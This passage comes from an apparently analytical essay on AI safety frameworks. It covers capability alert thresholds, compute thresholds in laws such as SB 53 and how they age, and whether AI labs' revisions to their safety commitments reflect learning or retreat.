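OpenAI may well have been honest about its original intent, but it explained that intent when it released the model. A company that decides what a rule means at the moment the rule applies comes close to rewriting it. The dispute also shows a weakness in laws like SB 53, because a regulator can enforce a company's framework only if it can establish what the framework requires.

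Google DeepMind handles uncertainty by setting an alert threshold below each Critical Capability Level. If a model passes the alert threshold, the company considers that a model might reach the level before the next tests. In June 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the Critical Capability Level.

An alert threshold lets a company admit uncertainty without calling a model dangerous or safe. It also gives staff time to prepare, which a single threshold does not. But passing the alert threshold requires less of the company than reaching the full capability level, so Google has a reason to classify a borderline model as having passed only the alert. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, have applied the stronger safeguards in some borderline cases. The warning can also reach the public late. Google opened an experimental version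 of Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March 2025, weeks before it published any safety findings about the model.

### How a number in a law ages

Lawmakers who use training computation as a trigger avoid most of these arguments, because developers can count operations. The count keeps its meaning, but the ability it stands for changes. Suppose better methods let developers reach the same ability with a third of the computation each year, as in Anthropic's example. After *t* years, an ability that once took 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes only:

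10<sup>26</sup> / 3<sup>*t*</sup>

After three years this is about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is below even the European Union's trigger of 10<sup>25</sup>.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The figure includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Another user replied that the largest models, such as Mythos, could still have used more.

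SB 53 places its main duties on the developer, so they apply to Anthropic if even one of its models was trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Other duties apply to individual models, such as publishing a transparency report with each new frontier model. A Claude model below the threshold is not a frontier model under the act, however capable it is, though Anthropic publishes system cards for such models anyway. The gap is larger for a company that never trains a model above the threshold. Its models could match some of the year's leading models, and it would still have no duties under these rules.

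A fixed computing threshold can also cover too many models. As computing gets cheaper, more small companies will be able to afford 10<sup>26</sup> operations for models that are no longer remarkable. California's $500 million revenue test exempts most of these companies from the state's strictest rules, but it doesn't extend those rules to efficient models that fall below the computing threshold.

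Lawmakers can plan for thresholds to become outdated. The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold, and can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. California requires its Department of Technology to review the act's definitions every year from 2027, but the department can only recommend a new threshold to the legislature. International agreements may be harder to update. backslashN points out that many proposals rely on monitoring large computing clusters, which would miss dangerous models that can be trained on smaller ones.

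OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using pretraining loss instead, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It reflects better methods as well as more computation. Each company would promise not to go below a given loss until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that loss has drawbacks as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so a limit on loss alone could have missed much of the acceleration that Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

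### Telling learning from retreat

Revising a scale can improve it. NASA took 15 years to define its readiness levels formally and later added two more, which helped engineers. Those changes did not release NASA from a duty it was about to face, whereas several of the AI revisions released labs from such a duty or made one less likely to apply.

| Revision | Timing | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops "low" and "medium", April 2025 | Three months before its first High rating in biology | A judgement about safeguards replaces a rating of the remaining risk |
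| Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 security, May 2025 | Eight days before it first applied ASL-3 | Fewer attackers to defend against |
| Anthropic removes the entry-level researcher threshold, February 2026 | Two weeks after it said ruling the threshold out was getting harder | A duty becomes a recommendation |
| Anthropic rewords the doubling threshold, July 2026 | A week before the date by which METR thinks models may have crossed it | Steady or slowing progress no longer counts, even if AI is what sustains it |

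The timing is suspicious, but it also has an innocent explanation, because people often notice that a rule is badly written only when they have to apply it. Anthropic excluded insiders because, it argued, the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and a few employees who might steal the model hardly changed that danger. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

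A better test is to apply the old and new wordings to the same model and publish both results. If the company has only clarified its meaning, the ratings should agree. If they differ, readers can see which models pass only under the new wording. Anthropic could have done this for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with little extra work, because it had just finished rating the model under the old wording.

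The direction of the changes also matters, because a company that is learning should sometimes find that a rule was too loose. Anthropic added thresholds in 2024 and 2025 for AI research and for help to state weapons programmes, but its models were still some way from both. When rules were about to apply, it mostly loosened them. Its declaration of November 2026 is an important exception, because Anthropic accepted a rating that it could probably have put off.

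It also matters whether the company explained the change and replaced the old promise with something readers can check. Anthropic explained its July revision in detail, saying that the threshold should identify progress that keeps accelerating. But Williams and Freund found no explanation of why version 3.0 dropped references to cyber operations. Six months later, OpenAI gave a model its highest rating in that field.

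Some of the new goals are fairly easy to check. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met one in October 2026, almost three months early. It had promised to develop an internal method, at least as effective as all the outsiders it pays, for finding ways around its biological safeguards. Anthropic judged the result itself, but it had set the standard and the deadline in advance.

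By these tests, dropping the detailed plans for ASL-4 looks mostly like learning, because Anthropic had never managed to write them. Removing the entry-level researcher threshold looks more like retreat, because a model was close to it and the duty attached to it became optional. Companies could make such cases easier to judge by adopting a rule from medical trials, where researchers register what they will measure before they see results. A looser threshold would then apply only to models the company had not begun to test.
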